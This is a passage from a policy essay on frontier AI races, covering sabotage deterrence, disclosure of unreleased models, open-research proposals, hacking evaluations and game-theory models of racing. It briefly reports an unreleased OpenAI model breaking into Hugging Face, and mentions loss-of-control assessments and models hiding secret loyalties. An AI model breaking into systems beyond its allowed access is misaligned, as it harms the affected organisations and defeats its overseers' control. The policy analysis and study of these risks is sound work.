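2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre itself.
5. The attacker threatens or hits targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret tampering is particularly attractive because training is unpredictable, so the victim might blame a bad result on chance. Open attacks are hard to prevent. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The three writers conclude that any country racing for dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project, and that knowing this should discourage countries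 from trying. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a danger, not recommending attacks.

One argument for secrecy is that a leading developer that said nothing about its model's capabilities might finish its project before a foreign government decided to act against it. If a company announces that its model can do AI research without human help, a rival government may decide that the project has become intolerable, since even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. Sabotage could also do lasting damage, because a developer that used a corrupted model to train the next one might pass the corruption on.

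Hendrycks and colleagues, who developed the theory, draw almost the opposite conclusion, because deterrence works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. A country confident that it could hide its project until the end would have no reason to hold back. Its rivals, unable to see inside its data centres, would have to act on suspicion and might attack data centres that only run consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours of a country fortifying its data centres could start a crisis. They want countries to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections like those under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for hidden missile deployments.

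The inspections they propose could reveal very little. An AI system inside the facility might examine the code and report only whether anyone there was building a dangerous new model. They also think policy should focus on three abilities: sophisticated hacking, expert-level virology and fully automated AI research. A government that takes the threat of sabotage seriously therefore has good reason to tell its rivals, at least in confidence, how capable its models are in these areas, while keeping its training methods secret.

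Better protection against theft could make sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if AI-driven surveillance and better security made frontier projects very hard to hack or sabotage in secret. Rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and colleagues likewise think that trying to make companies proof against superpowers would increase the risk of escalation. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lock its projects down and keep a healthy lead. Under MAIM, rivals would want to attack exactly that kind of project, so a government can't fully follow both his advice and that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

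This is all a forecast of how governments would behave, and they might be more timid or more reckless than predicted. But the danger of sabotage is a weak argument for secrecy, because the argument depends on the hope that a huge project could stay hidden from the countries most determined to find it.

### Trade secrets and bad publicity

Companies also keep secrets to make money. Anthropic said it withheld the details of its research speedup to avoid helping others go faster. Competitors could have profited from those details too, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page which reason mattered more to the company.

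One respectable argument for trade secrets is that a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself earns less from them, and may therefore spend less on research. Bostrom describes this as a long-standing idea in economics but doesn't find it decisive, because copying takes time and a pioneer keeps some advantage even when its ideas are public. The argument also applies mainly to methods, and disclosing a capability level reveals less. It can still help competitors, though. If a company's scores jump when everyone knows it has no new chips, competitors can infer that it has found a better method. They can also time their own releases to spoil the launch, and customers may stop buying the current model while they wait for the next. A fair disclosure rule would try to limit these commercial losses, but they don't endanger national security.

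The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, supports mandatory transparency. In 2025, while advising a California group that was drafting recommendations on frontier AI, it acknowledged that such rules raise concerns about privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation. It added that in the United States they may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. CDT also said that a company with a dangerous model may see disclosure as a risk to its reputation, and that companies have stronger reasons to go back on earlier promises of openness as their models become more capable.

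CDT's standard for useful disclosure makes trade secrets harder to protect. CDT thinks a summary that rates a model's risk as "low" or "medium" has limited value by itself, because testing methods are still immature and outsiders need enough detail to repeat and criticise the tests. Publishing only a score would do a company little commercial harm, but publishing how it got the score would tell competitors more. That detail would also make it much harder for the company to mislead people.

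A company that fears spies or competitors has a reason not to publish its results, but no reason to withhold them from officials with security clearances, provided those officials can keep them safe. Only a company worried about embarrassment or regulation gains from hiding a dangerous capability from the government, and that kind of secrecy benefits the public least.

A company's spending on security is also evidence of how seriously it takes the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies call their work vital to national security and then reject basic security measures that would slow them down. He thinks the country would be better off if every company accepted a 10% slowdown in return for keeping its secrets, but a company that accepted it alone would fall behind its competitors. AI Frontiers adds that SL5 protection would be too expensive for any single company. That may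 excuse a company for not reaching SL5, but not for withholding its test scores from the government on security grounds while leaving its model weights where a competent thief could get them.

Openness is sometimes more profitable than secrecy. Bostrom lists several private rewards for it: researchers like to work where they can publish, managers can measure their own work against outside standards, and a company gains prestige by showing what it can do. A company free to choose what it discloses can therefore publicise the results that attract customers and recruits, and cite security to avoid discussing the others.

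## The case for going further: open research or shared models

Even if the law forced a developer to publish every test score of its best internal model, the developer would still own that model and the methods behind it. It could use both to pull further ahead, so it would have as much reason to hurry as before. Some people who worry about racing therefore want to make a lead impossible to keep. They think companies won't rush to win an advantage that their competitors will soon share.

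### Open research, locked weights

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the small forecasting group released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Their deal relies on "total research transparency", which would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models, including code, algorithms and experiments, almost as soon as they did the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, exempts customers' conversations in his interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

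The other big exception is the model weights. Companies would do their research in special data centres, watched by American and Chinese auditors, that sorted information into three stores:

- **An opaque store** would hold the weights along with some training data and settings. Nobody could look inside it, including the company's own researchers.
- **An internal store** would hold everything else, such as code and the AI systems' written reasoning. Only people inside the building could read it directly.
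- **A public store** would record whatever went in or out. Anyone could request something from the internal store, and the answer would then become public.

To make the weights hard to smuggle out, the data centre would limit outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day, and people would bid for a share of it. A thief using the whole channel would need almost four months to copy out a model with ten trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) stored at one byte each, and everything sent would also appear in the public store. Members of the public could rent computers inside the data centre and run experiments on half-trained models, just as the company's researchers do.

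### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project compares this plan with two more guarded ones. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors would work inside a security boundary, and the public would get reports after both governments had approved and perhaps redacted them. Under algorithmic security, researchers would have to stay on site and couldn't send any information out. For each plan, Kokotajlo's team guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects elsewhere.

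| Plan | What the public could see | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Could the public check safety arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Reports, perhaps redacted | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | About 14% | No |

The team members, who are not security experts, call these estimates very rough and would like such experts to make their own. Even total transparency doesn't leak everything, because some progress comes from huge datasets that outsiders can't easily copy. Filtered transparency leaks a lot because researchers remember ideas when they leave work. If the guesses are about right, giving up the security boundary would leak only another 20 percentage points of progress, since nearly half would have leaked anyway. Algorithmic security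 would prevent far more leaks, but only if companies could persuade their researchers to live in isolation.

Kokotajlo's team accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Under the deal, officials would have to decide which capabilities and algorithms were too dangerous. If research stayed secret, the only experts qualified to advise them would work for the companies they were regulating. If it were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes, and a developer would find it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model. To limit the damage from leaks, the team would have regulators steer companies away from new algorithms and towards improving their models with more computing power, which a spy can't memorise.

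A METR employee argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that open research would help outside examiners. For a recent report on risks at AI companies, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the danger of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that theirs didn't. It couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. With open research, outsiders could see those details for themselves. But the employee warns that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside auditing instead.

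The project also admits some drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. Critics add that nobody can take back a published discovery. If researchers published a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, or to strengthen models that anyone can already download, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

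### Sharing the model and keeping the method

Internal model transparency, another proposal from 2026, is a smaller step. Once a developer started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival developers use the model too, but it could keep the weights, code and methods private.

The proposal illustrates the incentive with school grades. Suppose Google DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for scientific research but a B- for coding. Anthropic builds a version of Claude that gets an A- for coding, then uses it to build another that gets an A+ for science. Anthropic overtakes DeepMind in DeepMind's speciality because a good coding model helps its owner improve its models at everything else. Companies must therefore pursue automated AI research to stay competitive, even if they think it is dangerous.

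Under the sharing rule, DeepMind could also use the coding version of Claude. It would have better scientific data, which it wouldn't have to share, so it could use Claude to build a better science model than Anthropic could. Anthropic would have paid for the coding model, but DeepMind would get much of the benefit. A company that saw this coming would spend less on coding models and more on advantages it could keep to itself. The author thinks this would slow down automated research without any regulator having to decide whether a model was safe.

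AI companies care who uses their tools. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The rule would also let rival safety teams test unreleased models. Those teams might have found problems that OpenAI missed in the model that led the Hugging Face break-in.

The author acknowledges that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind would have better tools. More companies would then be near the front, which would make it harder for them to agree on a slowdown. Companies would still want to build coding models because customers pay a lot for them.

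Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could offer its rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and the US government doesn't have the technical staff to check. The author still thinks checking would be much easier than monitoring whole data centres, because inspectors would only have to confirm that rivals could use every model the company used itself. That assumes the inspectors know which models the company is using. A developer could pass inspection by keeping one model secret and sharing the rest, so this rule would also need a reliable disclosure rule.

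### Would companies stop racing?

The best formal support for the idea comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which treats the race as a contest between three developers. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. In Gan's example, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that beats top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power to spend on research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

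Gan asks how much accumulated risk an extra month would have to remove before a developer would accept the delay. Waiting a month lowers the value of the payoff by 0.25%, because money that arrives later is worth less. Developers acting together would therefore wait if a month removed at least that much risk. A developer acting alone counts only its own third of the danger, so it would need three times the reduction, or 0.75%. At the speed Gan assumes for the race, an extra month would remove 8.3%, yet the developers still don't slow down. The remaining 7.55 points must come from the contest for the prize. That figure depends partly on Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research.

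If every developer published its findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, and no developer could improve its chance of winning by moving faster. Each developer's research would also make everyone's models more dangerous, so each would face the full risk that it added. The required reduction would fall back to 0.25% a month, and the developers would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace.

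Openness in practice would fall short of this. Gan notes that companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The AI Futures Project guesses that even total research transparency would leave a third of algorithmic progress unaffected. Companies could still compete over data and chips, and whoever found a new method could start training with it first. Internal model transparency is even further from Gan's ideal, because each company would still develop its own models in private.

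A company might also want to go fast when it has no hope of a lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies whose profits rise with their own capability at a rate α and fall with their rival's at a smaller rate β. If both improve equally, both earn more. Safety knowledge meanwhile advances at a fraction g of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Companies that are level with each other do better by pacing together than by racing together only if racing brings a yearly rate of disaster of at least

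(1 − g)(α − β)

which is the growth in profits that they give up by slowing down. Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow at a rate of 60% a year, and safety work advances at half the top speed. The rate of disaster would have to be at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which means a 26% chance in the first year. If the companies thought the chance was 5%, they would earn more by racing side by side, even though neither would gain on the other. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses, and companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would pace sooner.

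The two models differ on whether helping companies that are behind is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk depends only on the most capable model in existence, so a company that is behind can race to catch up without adding danger. In their pacing equilibrium, it does so while the leader waits. Gan assumes that each developer's models add their own danger, and total risk rises with the number of developers in the cases he calculates. Internal model transparency looks much better under Fudenberg and Koh's assumption than under Gan's.

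*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence that being behind makes people reckless. If companies behave like the volunteers, closing the gaps between them could make them less reckless, but a laboratory game is weak evidence about firms with billions of dollars at stake.

### If one country stays out

Governments would find it harder than companies to give up a lead, because their security is at stake as well as profits. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China might agree anyway because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States would have to decide that a tie was better than a lead that might end in disaster. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%.

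Publishing research wouldn't equalise the number of chips each country has, so the deal would also cover chips. Both governments would locate existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a secret project could use the published research, and each efficiency improvement would reduce the number of chips it needed. The decade estimate depends on regulators keeping new algorithms rare, which is hard when researchers everywhere can read the latest results.

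If China refused and the United States published its research anyway, Chinese companies would get American methods and share nothing in return. American developers might stop racing one another, but their government would see a foreign rival catching up and probably tell them to speed up. Gan finds a similar problem among companies, where rivals slow down only partway when one developer slows down alone.

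Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That is a reasonable argument for a speed limit but a poor one for publishing American research, which would give Chinese companies more to copy.

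Internal model transparency would work better in a single country. Its author thinks a rule for American companies alone would still reduce racing between them, though Chinese companies could keep automating their research and the United States would lose some of its lead. The author also expects China to want to join, because the rule helps whoever is behind. If China joined, American companies would have to give Chinese researchers access to their best unreleased models, and Washington seems unlikely to agree to that while it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

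## How far ahead unreleased models run

The case for disclosure is strong if unreleased models are far ahead of released ones and stay ahead long enough for someone to use the lead. Until 2026, outsiders had mostly anecdotes about this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published dates, scores and some training measurements for models they hadn't released, though each company chose what to publish.

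### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview has an unusually well-documented history. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, JP Morgan Chase and Google, which is also a competitor. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In its *System Card* (2026) of 28 May for Claude Opus 4.8, a model for ordinary customers, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model. The public first got a Mythos-class model in June with Fable 5, which blocks risky work in areas such as hacking and biology. By then Anthropic's staff had been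 using Mythos Preview for more than three months.

A rival caught up sooner than that, at least in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10. AISI published that result on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

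AISI also gave the models a set of shorter hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the average pass rates on the expert-level ones: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.7, which it sold to ordinary customers, but slightly lower than GPT-5.5, a rival's public model.

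Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview 65 days before AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had roughly matched it. That gap overstates Anthropic's lead, because it starts when Anthropic's staff got their model but ends at a public date for OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before customers did, so Anthropic's real lead in hacking may have lasted only a few weeks. Amodei's "several-month model lead" may still be accurate for other skills.

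In later tests Mythos Preview pulled ahead again. AISI tried a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a later stage, and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would split nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. But the checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a developer can make a notable jump in capability without releasing a new model. A disclosure rule that applied only to new models would miss improvements like this one.

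Both simulations use small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack on an army would go. They also don't test strategy or persuasion.

The risk of a coup depends partly on how long a company keeps such a model to itself. A commenter on *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* compared Mythos to Libya's radio station at the time of Gaddafi's 1969 coup, since each was valuable because there was only one. The commenter expected outsiders to put more pressure on Anthropic the longer it kept Mythos private, and thought the pressure would ease if a competitor caught up and released its own model widely. If so, the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 made a coup less likely, even though it gave many more people a capable hacking tool.

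### Models that outsiders have never used

Anthropic described two more internal models in a risk report published in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models, while Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which Anthropic had given to selected partners in June. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that the company had no plan to release Model 2.

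The public already had Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so the gap that Anthropic admitted to in August was modest for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for a later pair of models that also share an underlying model. On a test of scientific research, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. The gap was much larger in hacking and biology, where Fable 5 refuses some requests. The information in Anthropic's August report was also already old. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report came out on 14 August but covered only the period to 15 July.

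The gap between OpenAI's released and unreleased models has been most visible in mathematics. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that another OpenAI model, good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, would stay unreleased for months. Mills describes how an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs in autumn 2026. Such results show that OpenAI had the capability by a certain date, but not when it first had it or whether the model was equally far ahead in other areas.

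On 22 November OpenAI went further. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of its base models, which are models as they stand before the training that turns them into assistants. A base model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of

−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. OpenAI tested its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, those figures mean that the models typically gave the right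 token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reports that OpenAI's graph ends with an unnamed internal model that comes after GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a big step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the internal model. So OpenAI had a better model in-house in November 2026, but readers can't easily tell what it could do. Pachocki said it hadn't been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new ones to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

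Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the gap in months, but Brinton's figure of about five points on Anthropic's in-house index allows a rough one. Epoch AI, which runs the public index that Anthropic adapted, found that the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) trailed closed ones by eight points and four months on average in 2026. At that rate, five points would equal two and a half months. Epoch AI also notes that eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By that measure, five points would equal about five months. Anthropic's version of the index may not use the same scale, but a gap of two to five months fits the Mythos dates and is well short of a year.

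These cases don't yet support the forecast by Stix and colleagues that developers will keep models private for longer. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, longer than the public waited for a Mythos-class model in 2026. But if models are improving faster, the same wait leaves the public further behind.

### Leads between developers

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the index, GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. A company could have led for longer than that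 if it replaced its own best model.

Open-weight and Chinese models trail the most capable models by months. Epoch AI tracks both gaps, and *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, repeats the comparison for open-weight models on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen.

| Who trails | Behind whom | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, all-round ability | Closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
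| Open-weight models, hacking | Closed models | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | Closed models | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Chinese models | US models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is the most favorable to open-weight models. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI draws many plausible values for each model and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. In its method notes, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks significantly underestimate the lag.

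All of these lags are measured from a closed model's release. The time the closed model spent in-house has to be added to show how far open-weight models trail the best model in existence. The four-month lag plus the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first use and its announcement comes to between five and six months. The longest private-benchmark lag plus the wait of more than three months for a public equivalent comes to over a year. People who rely on open-weight models may therefore be far behind a company's own staff, even when the leading companies are nearly level with one another.

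Averages also hide the periods that matter most, when one company is far ahead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that leads come in cycles. One company pulls ahead by finding a new approach, such as training models to reason, and the others close the gap once they work out what it did. If so, a company's lead is widest just after a breakthrough, when outsiders know least about the new approach.

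A company can also lead in one skill and trail in another. In the scores Anthropic published alongside Mythos 5.2, the model's public counterpart, Fable 5.2, beat GPT-6 Astra on a hard programming benchmark by 49.1% to 42.8% but lost to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business workflows by 51.4% to 53.9%. Anthropic chose the benchmarks and ran some of the tests itself. On one of its hacking benchmarks, each company's model faced different tasks, so the scores don't show which company was ahead in hacking, the skill that worries people most.

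### Could a lead start to grow by itself?

Davidson's fast scenario, in which a four-month lead becomes worth three years of progress, requires AI to do the research that makes AI better. A company gains on its rivals only if its AI speeds up research more than theirs does. Suppose the leader starts *L* months ahead, counted in months of progress at the old pace, and now works at *a* times that pace while its rival works at *b* times. After *t* months its lead will be

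*L* + (*a* − *b*)*t*

If a company with a two-month lead doubles its pace while its rival's pace stays the same, after half a year it will be ahead by eight months of progress at the old pace. If the rival also speeds up, by a factor of 1.8, the lead will be only 3.2 months of old-pace progress, which the rival could cover in 1.8 months. The leader would then be further ahead in capability than when it started, but would have slightly less time to use its advantage before the rival reached the same level.

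Anthropic has published the most about its own pace. In August 2026, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is consistent with its estimate that AI had not quite doubled the pace of its research, because writing code is only part of the work. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it needed before, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the team would work only twice as fast.

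In September Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". Anthropic said METR's outside tests were consistent with this. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the doubled pace that METR reported at the company in October. METR's figure covers improvement from every cause, including more computing power, whereas Anthropic was estimating only the speedup from AI, which is the part that feeds on itself.

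The evidence behind Anthropic's judgment has been getting weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic's best tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence, and it now has to rely more on other evidence that outsiders can't easily check. To review the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR used internal monitoring results, details of a staff survey, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

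Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's progress has also sped up. The company's log-perplexity scores improved much more steeply in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly to automation. If that is right, a rival with enough money and chips could have made similar progress. But AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and Pachocki thinks many basic advances could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgraded one suddenly began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks AI research might go the same way, since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. That is an informed guess from someone who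 sees the internal results, but testing a new way to train a large model costs much more than checking a proof by computer.

By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at both companies, and neither had publicly claimed that AI alone had doubled its pace. Since both were speeding up, neither was obviously pulling ahead. The danger Davidson describes would begin if one started to speed up much faster than the other. Outsiders might not find out for months, because tests no longer register improvement.

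### The leads nobody would see

Nearly all the dates and scores for unreleased models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each decides what to report. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an internal model only when the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Epoch AI can rank a model only if it has enough public benchmark scores, so its count of who held the top place leaves out models that nobody outside has tested. The short leads in that count are only between models that companies chose to show.

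When a company releases a model it has kept private for months, outsiders can use its scores to estimate roughly how far ahead the company was. If companies had often held much larger leads, some of their releases should have kept the top scores for a long time, but none has since GPT-4. This is fairly good evidence that large hidden leads were rare between 2024 and 2026, at least among models that were eventually released.

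The check works only if companies keep releasing their best models, and they may stop. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use because they don't know how to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Her sources said internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, but that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. If a company kept training models without releasing them, the gap would widen with each new one, and outsiders would have no later release from which to measure it.

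Outside assessors can examine unreleased models directly, but so far have done so only occasionally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, one in February and March 2026 and one from August to October. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. In May, about two months after the first exercise ended, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on it. OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July, between the two exercises.

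## Does knowing a rival's level make a race more dangerous?

A law requiring developers to report on their unreleased models would inform their rivals along with everyone else. Defenders of secrecy fear that some of those rivals would then cut their safety work to win the race. Economists and political scientists have studied this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. They write down what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

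In models of races, knowing a rival's level can make competitors more or less reckless, depending on how close the rivals are, how likely a small lead is to win, and whether competitors can react to each other during the race.

### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race to build a powerful AI. Each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed. The best performer always wins, and if it has skimped on safety, it may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. When the developers are bitter enough rivals, the race is more dangerous if they know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. This result matches Bostrom's warning about transparency in his later paper on openness.

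*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. The earlier model is a limiting case of this one, and the easiest case to work through.

Each state has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so going from no safety work to complete safety lowers performance as much as losing one unit of capability. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its technology works properly. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves both states with nothing.

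A state that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins without a disaster, the state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the state minds losing to this rival. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1 to the state, which is not much better than a disaster.

Suppose that both states know both capabilities. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the laggard can expect 0.1*s*. If the laggard wins with safety *t*, it can expect *t*. The laggard is therefore willing to cut its own safety as far as 0.1*s* in order to win, and the leader has to stay ahead of it even then. So the leader's safety can exceed 0.1*s* by no more than the gap in capability:

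*s* − 0.1*s* = gap, so *s* = gap / 0.9

With a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Narrowing the gap to 0.09 lowers the safety level to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win, so the risk disappears. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader with a gap of 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which cuts the risk from 90% to 70%.

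### What each side knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions:

- neither state knows any capability, including its own;
- each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, which they call private information;
- both states know both capabilities, which they call public information.

A disclosure duty would move a race from private information, where each developer knows only its own level, towards public information, where developers also know their rivals' levels. Spying can have the same effect, and if it had already made secrets impossible to keep, a disclosure duty would tell rivals nothing new.

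When capabilities are private information, a state can base its safety level only on its own capability. In the limiting case it chooses *x* / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Weak states take the biggest risks, because a weak state can win only if its rival is also weak, and it has little performance to give up for safety.

In one example, two states have an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of 1.4 and 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 1.4 / 1.9, or about 0.74, and wins with a 26% risk of disaster. It accepts that risk because it can't rule out a rival just behind it. If capabilities are public, it can see that it leads by 0.9, so it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

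If both states have a capability of 0.5 but neither knows the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.26, and the risk of disaster is 74%. If capabilities are public, each sees that it could take the lead by cutting safety slightly. They undercut each other until neither has any safety left, and disaster is certain.

So the same announcement can prevent a disaster or cause one, and a law has to apply before anyone knows which kind of race it will be. To find the average effect, Emery-Xu and colleagues draw each state's capability at random from a range between zero and a maximum, μ (mu). In the limiting case, with an enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

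| Maximum capability (μ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33% | 58% | 56% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

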